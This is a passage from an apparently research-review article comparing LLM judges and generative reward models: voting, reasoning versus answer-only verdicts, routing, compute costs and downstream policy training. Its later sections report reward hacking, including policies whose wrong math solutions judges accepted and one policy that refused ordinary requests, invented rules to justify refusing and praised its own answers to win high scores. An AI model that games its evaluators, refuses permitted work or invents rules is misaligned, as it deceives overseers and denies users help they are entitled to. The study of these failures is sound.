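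Voting across different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialized judging model was confidently wrong. Language models used as judges repeated its answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. Human raters had disagreed on many of these cases, so some of the labels may be debatable, but a vote would not have fixed the errors either way.

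### Summed scores in DeepSeek-GRM

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model designed to benefit from repeated sampling. For each prompt, the model writes principles for judging the responses, such as factual accuracy or clarity, then writes a critique based on them and scores every response from 1 to 10. Training began with sampled judgments that agreed with the labels, then used GRPO to reward the model for giving the best response the highest score.

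To combine several samples, Liu and colleagues add up each response's scores:

| Sample | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 21 | 19 |

A majority vote would be tied here, with one win each and one draw. The sum favors A because it reflects the size of each gap. It also allows finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10. But one extreme score can outweigh several moderate ones, even if it is wrong.

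The researchers also trained a scalar model to filter the samples. It predicts whether a sample's principles and critique led to a correct judgment, and only the half it rates highest counts toward the total.

The table shows results for the version with 27 billion parameters. The overall figure is an average over RewardBench, both parts of PPE, and RMB:

| Method | Overall | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness |
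| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random sample | 67.9% | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| One judgment, most likely token at each step | 69.9% | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| 8 samples | 70.6% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| 32 samples | 71.0% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Best 4 of 8 samples | 72.0% | 66.4% | 63.0% |
| Best 16 of 32 samples | 72.8% | 67.2% | 63.2% |

Liu and colleagues report that 32 samples improve accuracy by 3.1 points over one random sample, or by 4.9 points with the filter. But a developer who wanted only one judgment could have the model pick the most likely token at each step, which is two points more accurate than a random sample. Compared with that baseline, the gains are 1.1 and 2.9 points. Eight samples give most of the benefit of 32.

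Liu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of sampling to the variety of principles that the judge writes. But the principles seem to improve each judgment more than they improve voting. Removing them lowered the accuracy of a single judgment from 69.9% to 67.5%, while the gain from voting over eight samples fell from 0.7 to 0.5 points.

On PPE's correctness pairs, taking 32 samples instead of one raised the judge's accuracy by only 0.6 points. When Liu and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer as a reference, its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. The judge could compare responses with a correct answer but often couldn't work one out itself, even with more samples. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a scalar model trained on the same preference data, scored 66.7% in one pass.

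The filter helped more, probably because it is in effect a second trained judge. Most of its benefit on the correctness pairs came from instruction following, where it raised accuracy with 32 samples from 61.0% to 70.4%. On the other four correctness tests, it added between 0.6 and 2.6 points. Keeping only the best of the 32 samples raised overall accuracy on correctness further, to 65.2%, but lowered accuracy on RMB from 69.7% to 65.2%.

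How the judge expresses its verdict also affects how much sampling helps. Liu and colleagues trained another judge that named a winner instead of giving scores. Over eight samples, a majority vote raised its overall accuracy from 67.0% to 67.6%, while using the probabilities of its verdict tokens raised it to 68.1%. A version of Critique-out-Loud gained only 0.3 points from averaging eight scores. Its scores hardly varied, even though its critiques varied a lot.

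### Comparisons at equal cost

Yan and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between stages and votes. They gave SC² and majority voting the same number of calls to GPT-4, which did all the work in both. Eight calls might pay for four tables, three comparisons between them and one verdict, or for eight separate votes. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on 100 pairs was:

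| Calls | Majority vote | SC² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| 15 | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| 24 | 79.6% | 81.2% |

SC² does slightly worse with eight calls and slightly better with more, but the differences are only one or two pairs out of 100. Most of SC²'s earlier lead over voting may therefore have come from its additional calls or from the second model. Methods that make the same number of calls can also generate different amounts of text. In a separate test, SC²'s tournament reached 71% accuracy with 2,651 generated tokens, while comparing every table with every other reached 73% with 13,272, about five times as many.

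*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with a review of the judge's own reasoning, but its results are harder to interpret because they lack such a baseline. The judge is trained to choose between two responses and also between two of its own analyses of them. It writes eight judgments and picks the most confident one, measured by the average log-probability of each judgment's least probable tokens. It then compares each of the other seven analyses with that one. The judge takes a vote among the analyses it considers better, and includes the most confident judgment only if there are none or the vote is tied.

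This procedure raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 75.2% to 76.4% for a model with four billion parameters, and from 76.6% to 77.3% for one with eight billion. It requires 15 outputs instead of one, and the main results don't include an ordinary vote over 15 judgments or over the first eight. DeepSeek-GRM gained 0.7 points just from adding up eight samples, so voting alone might explain much of the improvement. On PPE's human votes, the review and vote raised accuracy by 0.3 points for the smaller model and lowered it by 0.3 points for the larger one.

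## Which comparisons benefit, and what the extra computation costs

In tests that run one model twice on the same pairs, once with long reasoning and once with little or none, reasoning helps most with math, code and logic, and much less with safety and factual knowledge. These tests are better evidence than published averages, which rarely show which comparisons need reasoning because they mix different models, training data and subjects.

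### Turning thinking on and off

Developers can switch off the thinking mode of a Qwen3 model, which makes it useful for this kind of test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, had three sizes of Qwen3 judge pairs in both modes, without training them as judges. The test sets were JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The table shows overall accuracy, and how many times more tokens the judge used with thinking on:

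| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Token ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | About 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | About 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | About 6 |

With thinking off, the prompt still instructed the judge to write a short explanation before its verdict, so the comparison is between brief and long reasoning. The token ratios would be far higher against a judge that gave its verdict as a single letter with no explanation.

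Thinking improved accuracy most in math and coding, where it also took the least extra computation per point gained. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The amount of extra computation also varied with the material. With Qwen3-4B, thinking used 3.4 times as many tokens on a set of safety pairs and 11.2 times as many on Magpie Ultra, a set of synthetic instructions.

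Zhang and colleagues illustrate the pattern with individual judgments. One math problem required counting how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The multiples of 7 contribute seven factors and 49 contributes one more, for a total of eight. The judge preferred a more detailed solution that had miscounted the contribution of 49 when thinking was off, but did the calculation and chose the correct solution when thinking was on. Thinking was unnecessary for a question about why Mars looks red. One response credited iron oxide and the other wrongly credited copper oxide, and the judge spotted the error with or without thinking.

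In a third case, thinking made the verdict worse. One option in a multiple-choice medical question was about testing vibration sense with a 128 Hz tuning fork. With thinking on, the judge chose that option and rejected the response labeled correct, which had chosen a different one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to long reasoning, which can widen the evaluation and bring in irrelevant considerations.

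A simpler explanation also fits this case. The judge lacked the correct answer, and reasoning led it to rely on incorrect information. The judge that reasoned briefly hadn't established the answer either. It chose the right response partly because that response was more detailed and settled on a single option. On knowledge questions, more reasoning can't supply a missing fact, but it can lead a judge to change a correct guess.

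### Gains by subject in a trained judge

The judge that Wu and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B allows a sharper comparison, because it can give its verdict as the first token or reason first, using the same weights. Adding the word "tie" to the end of the prompt makes it reason. Over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, its first-token verdicts average 77.6% and its reasoned verdicts 84.2%. The gain varies widely by subject:

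| Test set and subject | First token | With reasoning | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench, Chat | 88.1% | 94.4% | +6.3 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 84.2% | 85.0% | +0.8 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 86.3% | 89.5% | +3.2 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 89.1% | 94.8% | +5.7 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 82.7% | 83.9% | +1.2 |
| RM-Bench, math | 75.7% | 89.4% | +13.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 64.9% | 75.8% | +10.9 |
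| RM-Bench, safety | 93.1% | 94.5% | +1.4 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.6% | 61.9% | −0.7 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 58.6% | 77.6% | +19.0 |
| JudgeBench, math | 78.4% | 82.1% | +3.7 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 67.9% | 81.0% | +13.1 |

The four-billion-parameter version lost 5.6 points on JudgeBench's knowledge questions when it reasoned. That subset has only 154 pairs, so the loss could be due to chance, but it is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found in untrained judges. LatentRM also did worse than a scalar model on safety pairs and precise instructions.

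The large gain on RewardBench's Chat section doesn't fit the pattern, and it doesn't recur in RM-Bench's chat pairs or in the results for Reward Reasoning Model.

Style affected the first-token judge no more than it affected the reasoning judge. On RM-Bench, the first-token judge scored 79.4% when the correct response had the more elaborate style and 81.5% when the incorrect one did. The scalar baseline in the LatentRM study did far worse in the second case than in the first. That baseline scored each response alone, while Wu and colleagues' judge takes both as input, which may remove much of the style bias without written reasoning. The two studies also used different training data, which could explain some of the difference.

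Wu and colleagues also counted how often reasoning changed a verdict for better or worse. They report two sets of counts, which agree for RM-Bench but not for the other test sets. On JudgeBench, for example, reasoning corrects 180 wrong verdicts in one table and 135 in another. The higher counts are almost exactly what would result if the verdicts with and without reasoning were unrelated. That is implausible for one model judging the same pairs, so the lower counts are probably right.

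By those counts, reasoning corrected between 55% and 60% of the wrong first-token verdicts on each test set. The share of correct verdicts that it reversed varied much more, from about 3% on RewardBench to 5% on RM-Bench and 18% on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is the hardest of the three, so some of the correct verdicts reversed there were presumably lucky guesses.

### Deciding when to reason

If reasoning helps only on some pairs, a developer can save computation by using it only on those pairs. This requires a router, which is a rule or small model that determines for each pair whether the judge should reason.

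Zhang and colleagues found that the simplest router, the judge itself, doesn't work. When they prompted each Qwen3 model to decide whether it needed to think about a pair, its output was yes more than 99.5% of the time.

They instead trained a small network, called RACER, on about 40,000 labeled pairs that the judge had evaluated in both modes. The network reads numerical summaries of the prompt and the two responses. It learns to maximize the share of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget. In effect, training sets a price λ for computation, and the router turns thinking on when

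expected gain in accuracy > λ × extra cost

Suppose a judgment with thinking off uses 1 unit of computation, and λ, the penalty per extra unit, is 0.02. For a math pair, thinking might raise the chance of a correct verdict from 0.60 to 0.85 and use 11.2 units. The gain of 0.25 exceeds the penalty of 0.02 × 10.2, or about 0.20, so the judge should think. For a safety pair, thinking might raise the chance from 0.92 to 0.93 and use 3.4 units. The gain of 0.01 is less than the penalty of about 0.05, so the judge shouldn't think. If average computation goes over budget during training, λ rises and the router chooses thinking less often.

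The pairs a router handles in use may differ from those in its training data. To prepare for this, RACER gives more weight to training examples where the router's choice led to a wrong verdict. At the setting used for the main benchmarks, an example with a wrong verdict counts e times (about 2.7 times) as much as one with a correct verdict.

On pairs like those in training, RACER matched or beat the accuracy of always reasoning at roughly half the cost. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on two related Llama models with eight billion parameters, one of which reasons at length. Always using the reasoning model gave 79.9% accuracy at 4.1 times the cost of the other model. RACER reached 80.9% at 2.9 times the cost, while choosing between the models at random gave 76.1% at 3.2 times the cost. A router can be more accurate than always reasoning because it skips reasoning on some of the pairs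 where reasoning lowers accuracy.

Wu and colleagues' router needs no separate network. It uses two measures of confidence taken from the probabilities of the first token:

gap = |P(A) − P(B)|

sharpness = average of −log P(token) over the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B

The gap is small when the judge has no strong preference between the two responses. Sharpness falls when more of the probability goes to tokens that aren't verdicts. The judge reasons only if both measures are below their thresholds, which are 0.642 and 15.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues set each threshold at the measure's average value for training pairs where the first token was the correct verdict.

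Suppose the judge gives the two responses in the train journey example probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The gap of 0.40 is below its threshold. The judge then goes on to reason if sharpness is 13, but keeps its first verdict if sharpness is 17.

With these rules, the judge averaged 84.3% accuracy, compared with 84.2% when it always reasoned, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. It stopped at the first token in 38.9% of judgments. About 4% of those verdicts were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected fewer than a third of the errors. Token use fell by 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, where the judge was rarely confident enough to stop.

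A confidence rule triggers reasoning when a verdict may be wrong, even if reasoning won't improve it. RACER's objective avoids this weakness. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the smaller judge was right 63.6% of the time with its first token and 58.0% after reasoning. The router still made it reason on more than 90% of those questions, and accuracy was 57.7%.

### More training data instead of more reasoning

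Reasoning isn't the only way to improve a judge. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on 20,000 pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model from the same family of base models, was the product of about 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many. It writes nothing, but its average is only one point below that of the reasoning judge:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
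| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token, 20,000 pairs | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| Reasoning, 20,000 pairs | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
| Scalar, 20 million annotations | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 83.2% |

At four billion parameters, the scalar model averages 81.4% and the reasoning judge 81.5%. A very large amount of preference data can therefore provide much of the benefit of reasoning on these tests. RM-Bench is the exception, with a gap of 5.6 points at the larger size, perhaps because checking the small details that separate its responses takes more steps than a single pass allows.

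The models differ in more than data, since the scalar model scores each response separately. The comparison also does not show how much a judge trained on all 20 million annotations would gain from reasoning.

### Creative writing

There is less reason to expect a longer chain of steps to help with short stories than with math or code, because a short story has no answer that a judge can check.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LitBench* with 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a shared prompt. They counted the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. To make votes a better sign of quality, they kept only pairs in which the winner had substantially more upvotes and was posted later, so that it hadn't had more time to collect them. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time.

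Three kinds of judge were trained on 43,827 older pairs. The best Bradley-Terry model and the best judge that named the winner immediately both reached 78% accuracy. A judge trained to reason first reached 72%. The test set is large enough that chance can't explain the six-point difference.

However, the drop may reflect the explanations the judge was trained to imitate. Fein and colleagues took them from GPT-4.1, which picked the more popular story only 70.2% of the time when prompted as a judge. The trained judge did slightly better than GPT-4.1 but worse than models trained directly on the votes. The result is stronger evidence against imitating a mediocre judge than against reasoning about taste in general, since BTPO's reasoning judge beat a Bradley-Terry model on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

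Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reached the opposite conclusion with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs in genres from poetry to advertising. They removed responses with factual errors, serious grammatical faults or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest for creativity, and a pair entered the test set only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better.

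Averaged over both languages, the four scalar models score 52.7% and the three generative models that reason score 64.6%, a gap of 12 points. The paper's headline gap of 29 points comes from comparing the same scalar average with the 81.8% that one reasoning model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored in English.

Even the smaller gap can't be attributed to reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. One of the scalar models was built to grade mathematics. Two unrelated scalar models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The most informative comparison is between two RM-R1 models with seven billion parameters, both of which reason before judging. One scored 81.8% in English and the other, built on a base model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 56.8%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the higher score.

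Ying and colleagues also prompted 14 general-purpose language models as judges, and found no consistent advantage for those built to reason. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English at high reasoning effort, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no thinking mode, scored 68.7%. These scores again come from different models, and the researchers asked every judge to justify its choice.

LitBench is therefore the only one of these tests that compares similar judges trained to answer with and without reasoning, and the judges that reasoned did worse. Nobody seems to have run the simplest experiment on creative writing, which is to compare one current model's judgments with its thinking turned on and off.

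### Research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested another kind of judgment without an answer key. It asked AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred, and varied how much the models reasoned.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Researchers with different views then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The benchmark uses only judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That leaves 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time.

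Claude Fable 5 did best. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. None of the other four models in this experiment, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, improved in both settings.

A rise from 48% to 60% is about 11 of the 92 pairs, and each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Many pairs also share a proposal, so they provide less information than independent pairs would. The gain is more credible because it appeared in two settings, but it only moved Fable 5 from chance to slightly above chance. None of the other frontier models that Baig and colleagues tested did clearly better than chance, and no model came close to the experts' 77%.

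Some of the remaining errors came from applying the wrong standard, which more reasoning is unlikely to fix. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor the models could form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used few tokens and had no web search. That would limit the achievable accuracy. *TastyBench* measured research taste differently, by asking models which papers would gather citations faster. Frontier models did poorly there too, although the benchmark's authors suspect that citations are a flawed measure.

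### The cost of a million comparisons

Suppose a developer trains a policy with GRPO, samples eight responses to each prompt, and has a judge compare every pair. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so about 35,700 prompts produce a million comparisons.

Wu and colleagues timed their 8-billion-parameter judge on one Nvidia A100, a common data-center GPU, with one comparison at a time. The table extends their averages to a million comparisons, assuming that accuracy matches the benchmark averages:

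| Method | Seconds per comparison | GPU hours | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token | 0.12 | 33 | 776,000 |
| Reasoning when unsure | 19.1 | 5,300 | 843,000 |
| Always reasoning | 26.1 | 7,300 | 842,000 |

Reasoning on every comparison adds 66,000 correct verdicts and uses more than six minutes of GPU time for each one added. Based on the gains on RM-Bench, and assuming every trace takes equally long, each additional correct verdict would take about three minutes in math and half an hour in safety.

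These times exaggerate the difference, because a GPU that writes one trace at a time is mostly idle, and a developer would normally process many comparisons together. If each trace has 1,000 tokens and the GPU can write 2,500 tokens a second across all of them, the traces take 111 hours in total, and reading the prompts takes about 33 more. Under these assumptions, reasoning takes between four and five times as much GPU time as a first-token verdict, instead of more than 200 times as much.

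The reasoning judge could still use more computation than the policy. If the policy's responses average 500 tokens, the policy writes 4,000 tokens for each prompt, and the judge writes 28,000 to compare the responses. Scoring each pair in both orders would double the judge's token count.

A scalar model needs only one pass per response, or about 286,000 passes for the whole run. Even at 0.12 seconds each, they would take less than ten hours. The 20 million annotations behind a model like Skywork-Reward-V2 are expensive, but a developer pays for them once and can spread the cost over every later run, while a reasoning judge needs extra computation for each comparison.

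The choice of comparisons can matter as much as the choice of judge. Comparing each response with one fixed reference answer, instead of with all the others, takes eight comparisons per prompt instead of 28. This reduces computation by 71%, far more than the confidence thresholds do, but gives the policy less information about how its responses rank against one another.

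## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Static accuracy measures a judge on responses that already exist. During training, the policy keeps writing new ones, and each update makes it more likely to write whatever the judge scored highly. A flaw that barely affects accuracy on a test set can therefore dominate training. Suppose a judge always prefers a response that ends with a claim to have double-checked the answer. If only one test pair in 100 contains such a response, the flaw lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. But the policy is rewarded each time it adds the claim, and after enough updates it may add it to every response, right or wrong, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

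Test pairs can also be a poor guide because they differ from the prompts and responses in training. Malik and colleagues found that some reward models did well on RewardBench 2 but trained weaker policies, either because their base model differed from the policy's or because they had learned from different prompts. Even without these mismatches, four reward models that scored from 60.0% to 68.7% on RewardBench 2 trained policies that scored nearly the same on later tests, from 59.5 to 60.4. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the policy's own training prompts was a much better guide than accuracy on RewardBench 2 to which reward model would train the best policy.

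### Exploitation where answers can be checked

Exploitation is easiest to see in math, where a researcher can compare the judge's output with the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school problems with GRPO, using a judge's approval as the reward. The judge received the problem and the solution but no answer key, and output yes or no without reasoning. The table shows the results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) over 150 steps. Ranking accuracy is how often the judge initially scored a correct solution above an incorrect one.

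| Judge | Ranking accuracy | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.9% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The policies wrote fluent solutions that contained ordinary mistakes, and the judges accepted them. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, got every step right except the last sum, giving 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted the solution.

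Wang also trained both policies with a reward for correct answers. The larger one gained 5.4 points, which it had not done with any judge. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, within the margin of error, so the judges can't be the only reason it failed to improve, though they do seem to have caused its declines.

Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges with higher static accuracy ended up accepting fewer wrong solutions, with a correlation of −0.69. But static accuracy didn't fully determine the outcome. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B ranked solutions about equally well at the start, but late in training Qwen2.5-3B accepted 86% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 76%.

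### Answer-only and reasoning judges in creative writing

None of Wang's judges reasoned. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason with judges that don't, both on a fixed test and in training. The study, published in October 2026, used pairs of stories from LitBench and had four stages:

1. The researchers trained a reference judge from Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs, using Reddit votes as labels. It names the better story without reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
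2. The reference judge labeled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories.
3. Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Answer-only judges learned to imitate the label, while reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by GRPO.
4. The smaller judges trained Qwen3 policies by online DPO, in which the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, the judge picks one, and an update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

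At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on the fixed test more often than the answer-only judges did. The way they were trained to reason made a large difference. The untrained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 60.0%. Training on its own successful traces raised that to 60.7%, imitating traces from Qwen3-32B raised it to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%. The gap between imitation and GRPO may help explain why reasoning lowered accuracy in the original LitBench experiment, where the judge imitated explanations from GPT-4.1.

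The formula for DPO shows why a more accurate judge can still be worse for training. Let w be the response that the reference judge prefers and l the other one. For each response, take the log of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The loss depends on the difference m between the two:

m = log(policy(w) / start(w)) − log(policy(l) / start(l))

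loss with the right verdict = −log sigmoid(β × m)

loss with the wrong verdict = −log sigmoid(−β × m)

The constant β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. Subtracting the first loss from the second gives exactly β × m, so a wrong verdict changes the update by an amount that depends on the pair. The effects of a judge's errors add up if the errors all favor the same kind of opening sentence, but partly cancel if they favor different things. Two judges with the same number of errors can therefore train very different policies.

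Every ten steps, Raychev and colleagues collected stories from each policy and had the reference judge compare them. They converted the results to Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a scale where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. The table shows how far the policy trained by the answer-only judge was ahead when each policy was at its peak:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
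| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The answer-only judges, which were less accurate on the fixed test, trained the better-rated policy in seven of the eight settings. Their policies also lost fewer points between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 compared with 130 for the policies trained by reasoning judges.

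A separate set of ratings, which also included policies trained by untrained judges, shows one of these declines in detail. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating from the judge training it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two judges' ratings are on different scales, so only the directions are comparable. The ratings also fluctuate, and the policy was still at 577 ten steps before the end.

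Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with earlier versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better-rated policy than the 300-step one. Both versions reason and were trained with GRPO, so neither reasoning nor the training method can explain the result. It might be due to chance, since the study reports no repeat runs.

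Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five best ratings rose from 1,467 to 1,630 when the answer-only judge grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges did best at 8 billion parameters, with an average of 1,488, and slightly worse at 14 billion, with 1,437.

### How far the result can be trusted

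The answer-only judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so this difference, rather than reasoning itself, could explain why the reasoning judges were worse for training models.

The choice of reference judge is a more serious problem. Like the answer-only judges, it is a Qwen3 model trained by imitation to give its verdict without reasoning. If they share some flaws as a result, a policy that learns to exploit those flaws in an answer-only judge will also get undeservedly high ratings from the reference judge. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the answer-only judge began with the same line when the policy was at its peak. The reference judge can't detect this repetition because it compares only two stories at a time.

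In a small follow-up, Raychev and colleagues had another judge, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peaks. The answer-only side won 42 of them, or 52.5% (95% interval, 41.7% to 63.1%). They call this inconclusive, and it doesn't settle which side is better, but it does suggest that the reference judge's ratings overstate the answer-only side's advantage. The answer-only side won 17 of the 40 pairs from policies trained by 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of the 40 from policies trained by 14-billion-parameter judges, whereas by those ratings it should have won about 27 and 33. The second judge used a different rubric, and it too is a Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, so human readers would provide a better check.

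The eight settings also aren't independent, because they use only five pairs of judges. The 4-billion-parameter pair appears in four settings, so a quirk in either judge could affect half the results. The intervals in the table cover uncertainty in the ratings but not the variation from retraining the policies.

### A reference judge that reasons

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result with a reference judge that does reason, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. This model scored responses to a wide range of prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. They then used the Qwen3 judges to train three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

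Most policies trained with answer-only judges eventually got perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from the reference judge kept rising.

The reasoning judges in that experiment had first imitated the reference judge's own reasoning and then trained with GRPO. Liu and colleagues also tested reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone, and answer-only judges that received rubrics written by the reference judge. Agreement in the table is a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

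| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| Answer-only with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, GRPO alone, 4B | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, GRPO alone, 8B | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, imitation and GRPO, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, imitation and GRPO, 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |

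Static agreement again predicted training results poorly. The answer-only judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it collapsed. The two studies also conflict less than they appear to, because Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were trained only with GRPO, and several policies trained with those judges also declined.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on the reference judge's reasoning at three levels of effort, and the resulting judges averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies exploited the 43-token judge most severely, and judges that reasoned longer trained better-rated policies.

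However, the high scores came from deception rather than better responses. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same pattern throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, invented a rule to justify the refusal, and added text praising its own answer. The reference judge gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers added warnings to its instructions. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for a related benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

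The study therefore shows that these reasoning judges trained policies that the reference judge scored highly, but it doesn't show that those policies were useful. Their scores rose slowly at first, then quickly from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, probably because the policies had learned a deception that worked. Some of the earlier, slower gains may have reflected real improvement.

In both studies, the highest-rated policies came from the judges whose training most resembled the reference judge's. One possible explanation is that judges trained to answer or reason like the reference judge also learn its errors, so a policy that exploits those errors scores well with both judges. Neither study tested this directly.

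### Policies trained with Think-RM

Hong and colleagues used their judge, Think-RM, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared the policies' responses with a fixed set of answers from another model:

| Judge used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.1% | 24.5% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 33.1% | 27.5% |
| Short explanations, four votes | 41.1% | 31.7% |
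| Think-RM | 47.2% | 31.6% |

The policy trained with Think-RM won more often than the one trained with short explanations, but its responses were about 18% longer, and the advantage disappears after adjusting for length. Think-RM was much more accurate than the short-explanation judge on RM-Bench, but the two were nearly equal on test pairs from HH-RLHF itself, at 65.0% and 64.4%. Hong and colleagues give this as the likely reason the policies were similar. The result agrees with the finding that accuracy near the training prompts is the better guide to the quality of the trained policy.

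After the adjustment, the policies trained with the two judges were about four points better than the one trained with the Bradley-Terry model. But this difference may also come from the training method, because the Bradley-Terry model scored single responses while the other judges compared pairs. LatentRM's policy also beat the one trained with a scalar model, although that scalar model processed each response alone.

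### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

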